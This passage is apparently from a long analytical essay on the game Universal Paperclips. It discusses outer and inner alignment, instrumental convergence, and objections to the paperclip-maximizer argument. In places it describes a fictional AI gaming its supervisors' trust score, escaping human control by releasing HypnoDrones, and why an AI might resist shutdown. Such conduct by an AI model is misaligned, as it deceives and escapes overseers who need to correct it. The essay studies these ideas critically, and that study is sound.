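The Vice writer who grieved over the last inches of wire looked beyond economics and took the game to be a meditation on "what it means to desire and to pursue our desires", pointing to how the AI's subgoals behave. Raising demand helps until the AI can't meet it, and growth helps until the machinery becomes too big to manage. At several points, new subgoals replace all the old ones at once.

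On this reading, the Drifters are an unavoidable result of wanting anything. A fleet can't grow without producing some of them, so the AI creates its own opposition by pursuing its goal. The Drifters also understand before the AI does that a goal which consumes everything must run out of things to consume. The writer saw the Emperor's offer as giving the player two ways to respond to this discovery. Accepting exile means admitting that the goal was arbitrary and continuing to treat it as a game that never has to finish, while refusing means optimizing until the AI takes itself apart for clips.

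The writer's conclusion that all goals are self-defeating, because we eventually run out of whatever we use as fuel, is too strong. Someone who wants to finish a novel isn't defeated by reaching the last page. Nor is a paperclip maximizer defeated at the end of the game, since its goal was for paperclips to exist and there are thirty septendecillion of them. Only someone who also wanted to keep having a goal would feel the loss, and players often do. The Emperor's promise of "meaning and purpose" would tempt a person rather than a maximizer.

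The essay is more persuasive as an account of people. Its writer observed that players use up food, energy and time on a game and don't always notice when the goal has drifted from what they really want. The same thing happens to institutions. We build markets to make us prosperous and media companies to tell us the truth, and both can end up optimizing for results their designers would have found repulsive. The writer had earlier explained Bostrom's argument and Omohundro's drives at some length, and evidently thought that a superintelligence, a market and a tired player could all go wrong in the same way.

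### Can a clicker game criticize clicker games?

Maiberg got up at four in the morning to keep clicking. He wrote in Vice that he was "kind of embarrassed" by how much he enjoyed a game whose meaning he couldn't work out, and compared himself to a person who watches *Apocalypse Now* to get excited about war. He also compared the game to a Skinner box, the cage in which a laboratory animal learns to press a lever for food. He was very happy when an upgrade began to buy wire automatically, and he felt he was accomplishing something although he knew he wasn't.

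None of this depends on the story about AI. In 1983, David Sudnow published a book about his obsession with Breakout, an Atari game about knocking down a wall with a ball. Reed points out in *50 Years of Text Games* that much of Sudnow's book could have come from a review of a clicker game.

The objection is that Lantz used the same techniques he wanted people to think about. In *Use neuro-resonant frequencies to influence consumer behaviour*, published in New Normative, Nic Reuben asked, "Can manipulative mechanics ever truly act as successful commentary on themselves?" A parody of compulsive games has to be compulsive to work as parody, but then its players spend their evenings just as they would have spent them on the original. Reuben cited the precedent of Cow Clicker, whose author discovered that ironic engagement is still engagement, and suggested asking the publishers of money-making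 idle games whether revenue from ironic players is worth any less.

An essay on the course blog Critical Video Game Studies answers no to Reuben's question. It argues that all clicker games rely on the same principles to be playable, so the only way to criticize them is to stop giving them attention. A reader added the example of a clicker game that mocks capitalism while selling microtransactions, small purchases made during play.

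According to Reed, Lantz began his reply by saying that he had left out microtransactions and any pressure to recruit friends, and that his game comes to a definite end. These choices matter because a game can hold people's attention without exploiting them. The games Bogost attacked made money from players' attention, so their designers had a reason to keep them playing indefinitely. Schmalzer quotes Schüll's finding that the goal of slot machines is to "play the player to extinction", which means until the gambler's money runs out. *Universal Paperclips* ends when the universe has been used up, and it takes none of the player's money.

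Rhizome's critic joked more darkly about who benefits from the clicking, wondering after a few hours with the game whether Lantz was himself an algorithm using the brainpower of entranced humans to model a takeover. The joke recalls Philip K. Dick's novel *Time Out of Joint*, in which a man in a quiet suburb solves a newspaper puzzle every day without knowing that his answers predict where the next nuclear strike will land. It works because so many free games do have a hidden customer, though Lantz's browser game doesn't seem to have one.

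Some players' experiences support his view. The reviewer for How-To Geek, who had covered phone games for years and was sick of in-app purchases, finished *Universal Paperclips* in about six hours and saw no real reason to play again. Adler-Bell stopped about a dozen times while writing his review to play *The Division 2*, a big-budget shooter that gives players equipment and abilities in proportion to the hours they put in. He found this almost shamefully satisfying, but he named *Universal Paperclips* among the games he had loved without that shame.

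However, the game's ending is less definite than Lantz implies in his reply. The game ends only for players who refuse the Emperor's offer, since accepting it starts a new game.

Lantz also told Y Combinator in an interview that he does want the game to hook people, but "I want it to be consensual." To explain why the hooks are necessary, he gave the example of Shadow of the Colossus, in which the player hunts down huge, beautiful creatures because that is what one does in a game, and is left at the end with an empty world and a strange sadness. Lantz thought this would fail if players were only scolded for killing, because they have to want to do it first.

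This answers the course blog. A clicker game that nobody wanted to play could include the message that clicker games are compulsive, but people couldn't see their own compulsion by playing it. Players of a game they do enjoy won't necessarily notice their compulsion either, as Maiberg's embarrassment shows. The appeal to consent is weaker than the rest of the reply, because people who opened the link in October 2017 knew it led to a game about an AI that makes paperclips but had hardly agreed to be awake at four in the morning.

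### Scores that replace what they stood for

Nguyen, the philosopher who explained how players put down a game's goal, has also studied what happens when people can't put a goal down. He calls it value capture. According to Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, it happens under three conditions:

1. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Its surroundings, often an institution, offer a simplified version of those values, usually as a number.
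3. The simplified version, unaltered, comes to dominate the agent's decisions in that area.

Two friends of one of Nguyen's relatives spoiled a long European vacation in this way, refusing to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps for their Fitbits. Law students used to choose a school by asking what they wanted from a legal career, but once a magazine began to rank the schools, most tried to get into the highest-ranked one. The United Nations published its ranking of countries by quality of life with a long report on how crude the ranking was. Governments largely ignored the report and competed for a higher rank, although no reward depended on it.

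Nguyen doesn't seem to have written about *Universal Paperclips*. Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* (2026) picks out games from his latest book, *The Score*, including Civilization and Super Mario Odyssey but not Lantz's. His idea of value capture also fits the AI badly, because a paperclip maximizer never had richer values for a number to replace. It fits people better, and Carr's fable makes most sense as a case of it. The people who build AI want it as a means to make money, find cures or beat a rival, but the means can crowd out those ends.

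Nguyen's account also bears on Lantz's appeal to consent. People buy Fitbits because they know that the step count will get them moving, much as Lantz picks up a game in the hope of wanting what it offers. Nguyen still counts this as value capture if the number then comes to govern their decisions. He asks whether people keep checking the number against what they care about and drop it when it stops helping. By that test, Lantz's hope that players will lean back and think is a better defense of the game than their consent.

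Lantz insists that the goal of a game is arbitrary. Nguyen disagrees, having argued in his earlier work that designers use goals to specify a way of acting for the player to take on. The number of paperclips is a silly thing to want, but Lantz spent nine months making it interesting to pursue. Official statistics have to be easy to collect and compare, and nobody puts that work into making them interesting. This may be why Nguyen has come to worry more about bureaucracy than about games. He told Prospect that gamification, the practice of adding scores and levels to ordinary activities, is "just one head of the hydra".

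In an interview with Science Friday, Nguyen described "this kind of drift in my values". He took up rock climbing and philosophy for their own sake and could mostly ignore the scoring, but over time he came to care about the score. In the game, value drift goes the other way. The probes start out caring only about the number of paperclips, and those that stop become Drifters.

Numbers like these can also shape real AI systems. The University of Utah, where Nguyen teaches, gives the example of software that predicts which students will succeed. If the software optimizes for graduation rates, it ignores whether students become more curious or creative.

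The human supervisors in *Universal Paperclips* seem to rely on a similar number, the trust score. They presumably want an AI that is safe to give more power to, but the score rises more for curing baldness than for curing cancer.

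## The view that the game misstates the argument

The supervisors in *Universal Paperclips* rely on a poor measure of safety, but the decisive mistake comes before the game begins, when somebody builds an AI that cares only about paperclips. Players never learn how that happened, though the setting suggests that a paperclip company asked for such an AI and got it. Some of the people who worry most about AI think this is the wrong lesson, because they expect the trouble to come from goals that nobody asked for. Skeptics object to the thought experiment itself. They think a paperclip maximizer is so far-fetched that players can't learn much about real machines from a game about one.

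### Goals that people choose and goals that nobody chooses

Researchers split the problem of giving an AI a goal into two parts. Outer alignment means specifying the right goal, and inner alignment means training an AI that actually has that goal. The second problem exists because developers train a modern AI by rewarding some kinds of behavior, rather than writing its goals in line by line. Training makes the rewarded behavior more common, but the AI may end up with either the intended goal or a different one that led to the same behavior during training.

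Either kind of failure could produce something like a paperclip maximizer:

| Failure | What the builders want | What they train for | What the AI pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | A good supply of paperclips | As many paperclips as possible | As many paperclips as possible |
| Inner | A helpful assistant | Helpfulness | Tiny molecular squiggles |

An outer failure can happen even with a sensible goal. In an example on LessWrong, an AI asked to eliminate cancer could do exactly that by instantly vaporizing every human being. Another AI might try to increase the number of smiles, as a measure of happiness, and fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

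The usual analogy for an inner failure is evolution. Natural selection favored people who left descendants, but the people it produced also care about other things, such as sugar and sex, and they invented birth control. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up pursuing something that merely coincided with helpfulness during training. Once it could make as much of that thing as it liked, the result might seem as worthless to us as paperclips.

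Yudkowsky has since said that this was the lesson he intended. In a historical note, LessWrong's editors explain that many readers thought the example was about an AI specifically instructed to make paperclips. They renamed the paperclip maximizer the "squiggle maximizer", an AI that maximizes molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips. Nobody would order such squiggles, so the new name makes readers less likely to assume that the AI was told to make them. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* likewise took Yudkowsky's tweets to mean that the builders were aiming for something more useful and the AI happened to end up pursuing paperclips.

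The two versions call for different precautions. Someone who has learned only the outer version may conclude that engineers need to word their instructions more carefully, perhaps by adding a rule against harming people. But in an inner failure, the AI would pursue a different goal even if the wording were perfect.

More recent introductions to the risk put the inner version first or leave paperclips out. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, sets out MIRI's case that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. None of its five key points mentions paperclips, and one is that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. Two months later, Nate Soares, who wrote a book on the subject with Yudkowsky, discussed it on the Clearer Thinking podcast. The introduction to that episode, *Will AI superintelligence kill us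 all?* (2025), refers to "alien drives" that emerge from training, and to systems that are "grown" rather than "crafted".

### Is the game or the later reading closer to 2003?

Most popular accounts still describe an AI that was told to make paperclips. IFLScience's 2026 headline described an AI "designed to make paperclips". In AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, the AI's goal is to make exactly one million of them. Business Insider introduced the idea to the game's players in 2017 as "an ever-more efficient automated paperclip factory". Wheeler linked to the game in 2023 and worried about computers taking people literally, which is also an outer failure. LessWrong had last edited its renamed entry a month earlier.

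Lantz's game encourages this picture. The AI begins in a paperclip business, and its supervisors buy it more wire when it runs out. But the game never shows anyone ordering it to make paperclips. A player could suppose that the company wanted profits but training produced an AI that cared about clips. The limerick's later line, "If is follows ought, it'll do what they thought", fits either failure, since it leaves open whether the AI does what they thought.

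LessWrong's earlier entry also resembled the game. It described an AI of roughly human ability that might "earn money to buy paperclips, or begin to manufacture paperclips", much as Lantz's AI does in the first stage. Its list of related pages included "A clicker game based on the idea". Someone had posted a link to *Universal Paperclips* on the forum four days after the game's release, but the post received only four points and no comments.

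Bostrom's 2003 wording supports the game on one point, because he blamed the programmers' design of the goal system and didn't describe a good goal that went wrong in training. But he didn't write that the programmers wanted paperclips or worked for a company that sold them. Lantz added the factory and its customers. Bostrom's programmers might have asked for paperclips without thinking about the consequences. They might just as easily have wanted something else and built a goal system that produced paperclips by accident, which would be closer to what Yudkowsky describes.

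Yudkowsky's message from March 2003 mentions an intelligence devoted to paperclips but doesn't explain how it got that way, so it doesn't settle the matter. Researchers began to use the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" only around 2019. Yudkowsky could have had the idea long before it had a name, but neither of the earliest texts contains it.

The editors at LessWrong seem to have reached a similar view. In the entry's edit history, an early version of the note stated as fact that "the originally intended lesson was of inner alignment failure." Someone later changed this to report only what Yudkowsky had since stated. The renaming is also incomplete. Most of the entry still describes an AI making paperclips, and it concludes that programmers would need to give an AI human values, or the ability to infer them, for it to be dependably safe. It doesn't cover what to do if the AI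 fails to learn the values they give it.

A good defense of the game is that it starts after the AI has its goal. An AI that wants squiggles has the same uses for money, matter and human trust as one that wants paperclips, so the rest of the story could stay the same. The contributor who explained Yudkowsky's tweets also thought the outer version was worth teaching, because people have to be extremely precise with an AI that does exactly what they say, or it will "Goodhart the goal". The phrase refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Players of *Universal Paperclips* Goodhart the trust score for most of the first stage.

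### Robin Hanson and the "paperclipper"

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anything like a paperclip maximizer would arise, however it got its goal. Lantz paraphrased three of Hanson's recorded conversations about AI in his newsletter, under the title *Tales from the Drift Wars*. When the AI researcher Katja Grace brought up "the paperclipper", Hanson replied, in Lantz's paraphrase, that it was "a cartoonish extreme" and that we can't imagine an evolutionary context that would promote it.

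Hanson starts from human history. People's values on family, work, religion and much else have changed enormously, and he thinks arguments had little to do with it. Circumstances changed, and the cultures that adapted to them spread. When foragers became farmers, they took on farmers' values. Their descendants grew rich and have partly gone back to behaving like foragers, at least outside work.

Hanson expects AIs to start out fairly similar to us, since companies will sell more of them if they act as though they share their customers' values. He expects them to change after that as their circumstances do. In a competitive world, a creature that is loyal to its lineage and lets its descendants differ will tend to beat one that is loyal to its current form, as a paperclip maximizer is to an extreme degree.

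Hanson also thinks competition doesn't lead to uniformity. The earth has a great variety of organisms because there are so many places and ways to survive, though someone who knew only that the planet had sunlight and nutrients might have predicted a single best organism for using them.

Hanson's view is not meant to reassure people who like the present. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and thinks it will very likely destroy everything of value, said that most people would oppose AI if they believed what Hanson believes about how strange the future will be. Hanson agreed, but thought people would oppose nearly all change if they could see where it led.

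The objection's weakness is that selection needs competitors. Bostrom's argument applies most strongly to a single superintelligence with none, which could keep an unfit goal for a very long time. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a related worry with Hanson, that an abrupt takeover would leave people little chance to influence whatever replaced them. Aaronson found it hard to imagine a mind clever enough to take over the world but uninteresting. He still tells academic colleagues that no deep principle rules this out, and people who expect doom that none makes it inevitable.

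Lantz gave a better reply at the end of his post, where he suggested that people who fear AI are worried about catastrophes, not gradual change. There may be points in the space of possible values where a civilization gets stuck permanently, and he called these "rocks in front of our canoe, not distant shores." He noted that Hanson also fears getting stuck, through a worldwide agreement to stay on Earth and prevent large changes, after which humanity slowly decays. Anyone who thinks human governments could prevent large changes for that long will find it hard to argue that a superintelligence could not.

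Another doubt concerns what a world of paperclips would be like. In *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, suspects that a world committed to making paperclips would be "surprisingly rich". Lantz's game partly supports this, since its AI writes poetry, works on geometry and commissions laments for lost probes. But it does these things to earn trust or honor. If the player refuses exile, the AI takes apart nearly everything that made these activities possible so that it can make a few more clips.

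### Would a stupid goal survive?

The pseudonymous LessWrong writer lumpenspace developed the evolutionary objection further and tried to extend it to an AI without rivals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. It disputes the narrower claim that an AI which reflects on and keeps improving itself will stay bound to some simple goal it happened to pick up in training.

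According to lumpenspace, keeping such a goal puts the AI at a disadvantage. "Paperclip" is a human-scale idea that people understand well enough to order a box from Amazon. As the AI's physics becomes stranger, it has to keep translating between its new picture of the world and the old idea of bent wire. It must also refuse any change to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. Meanwhile, it may face rivals that want intelligence and power for their own sake and have neither constraint.

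The essay draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thought that the means that agents share, such as gaining resources and ability, turn into ends under selection. On this view, the agents that survive selection will want more intelligence above all. lumpenspace sees a hint of this in people, whose evolved wish for status has somehow led to rockets and abstract mathematics.

A paperclip maximizer can invest in intelligence too, as a means, and lumpenspace admits this. The disagreement is then about how much the burden slows it down and how long the race lasts. Suppose two fleets of probes start at the same size and one grows faster by a fraction *e*. When the slower fleet has doubled *n* times, the faster one is larger by a factor of

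2^(e × n)

In Lantz's universe a probe takes 10¹⁷ clips to build, and there is matter for 3 × 10⁵⁵ clips, so a single probe could double at most about 128 times before the matter ran out. Over that many doublings, a fleet that grows 1% faster ends up only 2.4 times as large as its rival, so a slower maximizer with a head start of two doublings would still be ahead. If the faster fleet grows 10% faster, it ends up about 7,000 times as large, and a small head start would not be enough. Nobody knows which figure is more realistic, or whether the burden would shrink as the AI became more capable.

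lumpenspace regards lock-in as the best objection to the essay, since a maximizer might only need to win once. The answer is that ruling alone is "not a retirement plan". The AI would still have to repair itself, watch for surprises and police its own descendants, and all of that takes intelligence. This could be a summary of the third stage of *Universal Paperclips*, where the player has no enemies except former probes. In a reply to a reader, lumpenspace added that Rome and the British Empire each dominated their world for a time and later came apart.

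But empires contained many people who wanted different things from the start. A maximizer's chores give it a reason to become more intelligent, which it already had, but no reason to want anything other than paperclips. Its goal would change only if its attempts to copy and preserve that goal failed. They might fail because real neural networks are messy, as lumpenspace points out, but the outcome would then depend on how well a superintelligence can solve an engineering problem.

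Selection may not favor intelligence. One reader gave the example of ants, which thrive because they suit their surroundings. If small programs could replicate using few resources and copy useful features from one another, huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete a few intelligent ones. That would count against both the paperclip maximizer scenario and Land's view.

Even if lumpenspace is right, people would be little better off. An AI that wants intelligence for its own sake has as much use for the planet as one that wants paperclips, though it would cover the earth with something else. Lumpenspace told readers that the essay doesn't argue for peaceful coexistence.

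It also doesn't refute Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because that thesis is about which minds are possible. Some writers move from that thesis to a claim about which minds are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people defend the modest claim when challenged and then rely on a bolder one, that intelligence and motivation will be almost unrelated. This makes hostile AI look more probable than the argument has shown. Lantz's game invites the same inference because its only AI wants paperclips.

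### What a thought experiment can show

Other skeptics distrust thought experiments as a method. In *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, October 2026), Erik J. Larson asks what such stories are good for. According to the essay's summary, we learn from them "less about artificial intelligence than about our own intuitions and fears". Larson begins with the philosophy of mind, where thought experiments are common partly because observation alone can't easily settle the main question. In 1714 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a thinking machine so large that a person could walk around inside it, as in a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing other parts but nothing that explained a perception.

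Larson also recalls Einstein, who at 16 wondered what the world would look like to someone running alongside a beam of light. That question gradually led to special relativity, which physicists could test, while philosophers still argue about Leibniz's mill. The paperclip maximizer resembles both cases. Nobody can observe a superintelligence, but the example makes claims about how goals affect behavior, which researchers can study in weaker systems. Whether a machine has perceptions is much harder to observe.

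Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes a similar complaint about existing technology. According to its summary, tales of AI developing a will to survive, seizing resources and manipulating people "say more about us than they do about language models". This claim is easier to test than a general suspicion of thought experiments because people can examine language models. But even if the stories come from our fears, they could still be true.

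Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Oxford institute that Bostrom founded, made a more careful version of the complaint. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he thought most arguments for accidental catastrophe relied on vague concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments, and he doubted that these were strong evidence. He was also concerned that the scenarios often involved a massive jump in the abilities of a single system. The release of the HypnoDrones in *Universal Paperclips* is a particularly abrupt jump in power.

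Defenders can answer that the paperclips only illustrate an argument whose premises can be checked without them. An AI Frontiers article accepts in its headline that today's AIs aren't paperclip maximizers, but still argues that they may be risky. This answer works better against Larson's summary than against Garfinkel, who also questioned the concepts in the premises. The game can't help resolve Garfinkel's objection, because Lantz decided in advance what the drones would do, and a player who watches them learns only about his code.

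### Why there are Drifters

Lantz has explained how much of the story came from the needs of a game. He began *Tales from the Drift Wars*, written more than five years after the game's release, by calling the player the villain. Humanity "basically goes down without a fight", so the player's real opponents are the player's own offspring, the Drifters. He thought that if the game has a hero, it is the Drifters. They aren't good, but they are different and keep changing, so they resist a player stuck on one goal.

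This sounds like Hanson's philosophy in the form of a space war, but Lantz immediately warned against reading it as a moral claim. He included the Drifters for the practical reason that a game needs conflict and surprises, just as a story needs an antagonist.

By the third stage the AI has got rid of everybody who could oppose it. A faithful version of Bostrom's story would continue with hours of uninterrupted expansion, and the AI would protect its goal more carefully than its own survival. Lantz needed an enemy, and only the AI's own copies were left, so he made value drift a side effect of giving them trust. The drift therefore isn't evidence that a superintelligence would be unable to keep its copies loyal. Nor does the player's eventual victory count against Hanson, because a losing player can keep launching probes and the Emperor of Drift concedes only when the universe has run out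 of matter.

The Emperor is also the only character in the game who talks about meaning and purpose. Aaronson had told Hanson that science fiction gives even its strangest beings human drives because readers couldn't follow the story otherwise. One of Lantz's readers replied that games need this less, since the player is already a relatable character and the AI can remain a set of numbers and buttons. But the Emperor wants to negotiate, so the game has to give the character something to say.

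The paperclip business that Yudkowsky's side objects to has a similar explanation. In a clicker game, the player needs a number to raise from the first click and some money to spend on raising it, and a small company provides both.

In other parts of the plot, Lantz kept to Bostrom's thought experiment when a more conventional story was available. His AI cures cancer because it needs memory, though an AI that hated people would have made a more obvious villain. He ended human control with one click on a project called Release the HypnoDrones, though a long war on Earth would have supplied plenty of conflict. The game states Bostrom's argument more accurately in these parts.

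Frank Lantz, the game's designer, would have found it much harder to write a game about inner alignment, because players have to be told what to make. Still, something like an inner alignment failure can happen in the players. The game gives them the goal of making paperclips and rewards them with rising numbers, and many end up wanting the numbers rather than the paperclips.

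## Does playing it teach instrumental convergence?

Most early articles about *Universal Paperclips* left out instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. Players might have learned it by playing. Over about seven hours, they add computing power, use up a planet and get rid of the people in charge, all to make more paperclips. Nobody appears to have published a study of what players learn from the game, so the best evidence comes from its design, courses that use it, and experiments with other games and lessons about AI.

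### The means in the argument and the moves in the game

Most of the means in the argument have a counterpart on the screen:

| Means | What the player does | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Adds processors and memory | The AI only adds hardware and upgrades from a list |
| Resources | Buys wire, then harvests the Earth and the universe | Hardly anywhere |
| Freedom from interference | Earns trust, then releases the HypnoDrones | Nobody is trying to interfere |
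| Keeping the goal | Fights the Drifters | Copies lose the goal, but the AI's own goal is safe |
| Staying in existence | Nothing | Nobody tries to switch the AI off |

The game matches the theory most closely on resource acquisition. Early on, the player watches the price of a $20 spool of wire. A few hours later, they harvest the Earth to make more wire. The AI's motives have not changed, and the player needs no new reason to want the planet.

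Players also learn what it is to want something only as a means. Processors make no paperclips, but players buy them because research leads to more clips later. The player on Reed's second-stage screen had spent most of the clips on machines, although clips were the goal. At the end, a player who refuses exile treats the processors as a means again, scrapping them once they are worth more as wire.

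The game is a weaker match for Bostrom's idea that an AI would protect its goal from change. The player often buys more trust for the probes, knowing that more of them will desert as a result. A player could easily conclude that goals tend to drift as a civilization spreads, which is closer to Hanson's view than to Bostrom's.

The game's biggest omission is a human attempt to shut the AI down. In the thought experiment, the AI acts against people partly because they might switch it off or change its goal. The supervisors in the game do neither, so players release the HypnoDrones to escape a limit on processors and memory, or because the project is next on the list. They can finish the game without asking why a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would resist being shut down.

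Lantz could have raised the question of why an AI might resist a change of goal by adding a single message to the game. If the supervisors had announced that the factory would switch to staplers, players who had spent three hours on paperclips would have looked for a way to stop them, and so worked out the answer for themselves.

### One goal and one route

*Universal Paperclips* teaches the "instrumental" part of instrumental convergence much better than the "convergence" part. Convergence is a claim about many goals, so testing it would mean taking a large number of goals and counting how many become easier to achieve with more computing power or more metal. The game has only one goal, and the fact that computing power helps with it is very little evidence about the others.

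A thoughtful player could still generalize, since operations would be just as useful to an AI whose goal was to make staplers. But nothing in the game requires players to make that connection.

The game also offers the means in an order that Lantz wrote in advance. Each research project appears when the player meets a condition, such as owning 75 AutoClippers, and has a fixed effect and a fixed resource requirement. A button presents the idea of buying out a rival or hypnotizing the public, so the player only has to gather the resources for it. metanomial's script, which carries out whatever project it has the resources for, gathers processors, money and trust much as a person does. A player can therefore follow the convergent route without understanding why it is convergent.

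This objection is stronger for the big turns in the plot than for the decisions in between. Players don't have to reinvest most of their clips, and those who spend too little on machines can see how slowly the total rises. Lantz also tried to make each step follow from the ones before, so a player may guess what the drones are for before releasing them. A correct guess would show understanding.

Players with different goals also converge to some extent on the same means. One who wants to see the ending, one who wants the fastest time, and a journalist who wants enough material for an article all buy processors. This is much as Bostrom would expect, but the players have little choice because the game has only one route to the later stages.

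One player's account suggests that the idea is easy to miss. A HackerNoon writer who finished the game in four hours and five minutes described the AI's growing memory and processing power, its pursuit of trust, the drones and the harvesting of the Earth, which together cover most of the list of convergent means. The writer drew three lessons: people too readily assume that a thing has agency, AI is little more than data, memory and computing power, and the failure to hold engineers accountable doomed humanity. The writer did not conclude that an AI with another goal would have done the same things. This is only one blog post, but the writer had paid close attention to the game.

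### The same code with a different product

*Machine Learning Simulator*, a browser game on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, is a version of the game with a different goal. It is based on *Universal Paperclips*, according to its opening line, but the player makes AI models instead of paperclips. Research papers replace wire, and the player gets more of them by paying $20 for a conference. A model sells for 25 cents, and the player starts with two points of trust.

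Most of the other changes are jokes about the field. Interns replace AutoClippers, and machine learning engineers replace MegaClippers. GPU hours, the time AI developers buy on specialized chips, replace operations. A player who runs out of papers can beg for more. Solving protein folding earns 10 points of trust, the same as curing cancer in Lantz's game, and discovering that llamas are intelligent earns 20, the same as curing baldness.

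At first this seems to demonstrate instrumental convergence. The final goal has changed from paperclips to models, but the means are still computing power, money and trust. Further down, the page also has panels for harvesting matter and designing self-replicating probes.

But the means are the same because somebody copied the code. They didn't have to work out what a machine built to make AI models would need. The copying shows where the original wording remains. The drones that produce papers are still called wire drones, and the description of a probe still gives its price as 100 quadrillion clips, although the game has no clips.

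The game can be evidence for convergence only if its result could have been different. Suppose a programmer renamed the product again, so that the AI's goal was to be switched off as soon as possible. Such an AI would have no reason to stay in existence, but the code would still offer it memory upgrades and a fleet of probes. Since the game would offer the same means for any goal, the fact that it offers them for models is not evidence of convergence.

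The new ending makes the script's role even clearer. Instead of releasing the HypnoDrones, the player researches artificial general intelligence for 20,000 GPU hours, then spends 50 points of trust either to make it open source or to profit from it. The game then displays the question "Was that the right decision?" and a thank-you message. The player has gathered the same kinds of resources as in the first stage of Lantz's game, but the programmer wrote a different outcome for that button, so humanity is not hypnotized.

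### Two games about building AI

A game could test convergence better if it fixed the rules of its world first and then gave players different goals. Designers could adapt Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about possible futures for AI, to do this. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes recurring patterns in the exercise, drawing on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games over four years. If players with different goals kept gathering the same resources, that would be evidence for convergence.

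It would still be weak evidence, because designers decide which resources players can gather, and people who join an exercise about an AI race expect to race. Facilitators' observations also don't measure what players learn.

Another game arguably models self-improvement more realistically. *RSI Simulator* (Robinson, 2026), written with Justin Wang for the investment firm Paradigm, introduced a web game in which the player runs an AI lab. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The player invests labor, computing power and data until progress keeps accelerating by itself. The rules come from published work, including the paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and economic models of research and automation.

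These models depend on elasticities, which measure how much one quantity rises in response to another. The most important one links the rate of discovery to the abilities of current AI. If that elasticity is a constant *e*, then

new rate of discovery / old rate = (new ability / old ability)^e

Doubling the AI's ability makes discovery about 1.4 times as fast if the elasticity is 0.5, and about 2.8 times as fast if it is 1.5. Anyone predicting the future of AI therefore needs to know the elasticity, which Robinson warns may change over time. The game's settings are "calibrated for pedagogy rather than predictive accuracy", but a separate tool lets people change the numbers and see the effects.

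The same measure can be applied to Lantz's formula for creativity. Going from ten processors to a hundred makes creativity accumulate about 19 times as fast, an average elasticity of about 1.28. This increase gives players a reason to keep buying processors, but the elasticity isn't an estimate of anything outside the game.

The two games also treat obstacles differently. In *Universal Paperclips*, wire, memory and power each hold the player back until a project or purchase removes the problem. Robinson argues that progress in AI research may depend mostly on the scarcest input. A lab could have an AI better than any human researcher and still have to wait for computing power and data, so self-improvement might come in spurts and stop long before any physical limit. Bostrom had allowed that expansion may not be worth the effort for an agent that can't easily get resources, and a player of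 *RSI Simulator* is more likely to be in that position.

Even so, RSI Simulator doesn't teach instrumental convergence. The player is a company trying to build superintelligence, so better AI is the end goal. In Lantz's game, the AI improves itself only to make more paperclips. A student could learn how fast self-improvement might go from Paradigm's game, but would need Lantz's to learn why an AI with an unrelated goal would improve itself. Robinson hopes RSI Simulator will make the subject more intuitive but reports no test of whether it does.

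### What teachers do with the game

At least two university courses have used *Universal Paperclips*, for different purposes. In *Unit 3* of a Davidson College course about the future, taught in autumn 2022, students began playing the game on a Tuesday and had to write a post about it for Thursday. A ten-minute video introduced the game, the sublime, and "hyperobjects", which are things such as global warming that are too large and long-lasting for anyone to see whole. The week's question was how long the future is.

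At Davidson College, the Tuesday reading was on the sublime in American technology, and that Thursday's lecture paired the game with the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking over thousands of years. This is a good use of a game whose third stage stays at 0% explored for so long, but it has little to do with an AI's goals. The college held its sessions on the "A.I. Apocalypse" two weeks later and assigned a book by the philosopher Susan Schneider for them.

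A Stanford lesson about AI risk includes the game, but only as a link. *Alignment*, a set of lecture slides by Moore and Gottlieb for a spring 2026 course in computer science and philosophy, lists it under the heading "AI existential risk", below Alan Turing's prediction that machines would at some stage take control. *How to make a moral agent*, the course page (Moore and Gottlieb, 2026), schedules two sessions on alignment for late May and doesn't list the game among the readings, so a student could attend both without playing it.

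The slides then set an exercise that is closer to what convergence needs, because it has several goals. Students receive three instructions for an AI:

1. Maximize the total well-being of all sentient beings.
2. Make the worst-off as well-off as possible.
3. Bring about the world that the most people most want.

For each instruction, a red team looks for a way to follow it to the letter with terrible results, and a blue team rewrites it to prevent this. The exercise is about outer alignment, but it could also cover convergence if each red team listed what its AI would need before it could start and the class compared the lists. The students themselves would probably put computing power and freedom from interference on all three lists.

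### Experiments on learning about AI

The closest model for a study of *Universal Paperclips* is an experiment with interactive lessons. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 605 American adults. About a third used a web page where they could change an AI system's settings and see the effects. Another third read the same explanations as plain text, and the rest had no lesson. The lessons covered four topics, including fairness and bias in language models.

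Everybody took a test before and after. The questions described realistic cases, one based on an Amazon recruiting tool that ranked women lower, and asked what had gone wrong and what might fix it. The second test also covered topics the person hadn't studied.

People with the interactive lesson improved on three of the four topics. Their average score on how datasets reflect their makers' views rose from 0.53 to 0.67 out of 1. But people who had no lesson on that topic also improved, from 0.46 to 0.58, so taking the test twice seems to have helped nearly as much as the lesson. If a study tested players only before and after *Universal Paperclips*, without a comparison group, a gain from retaking the test could look like an effect of the game.

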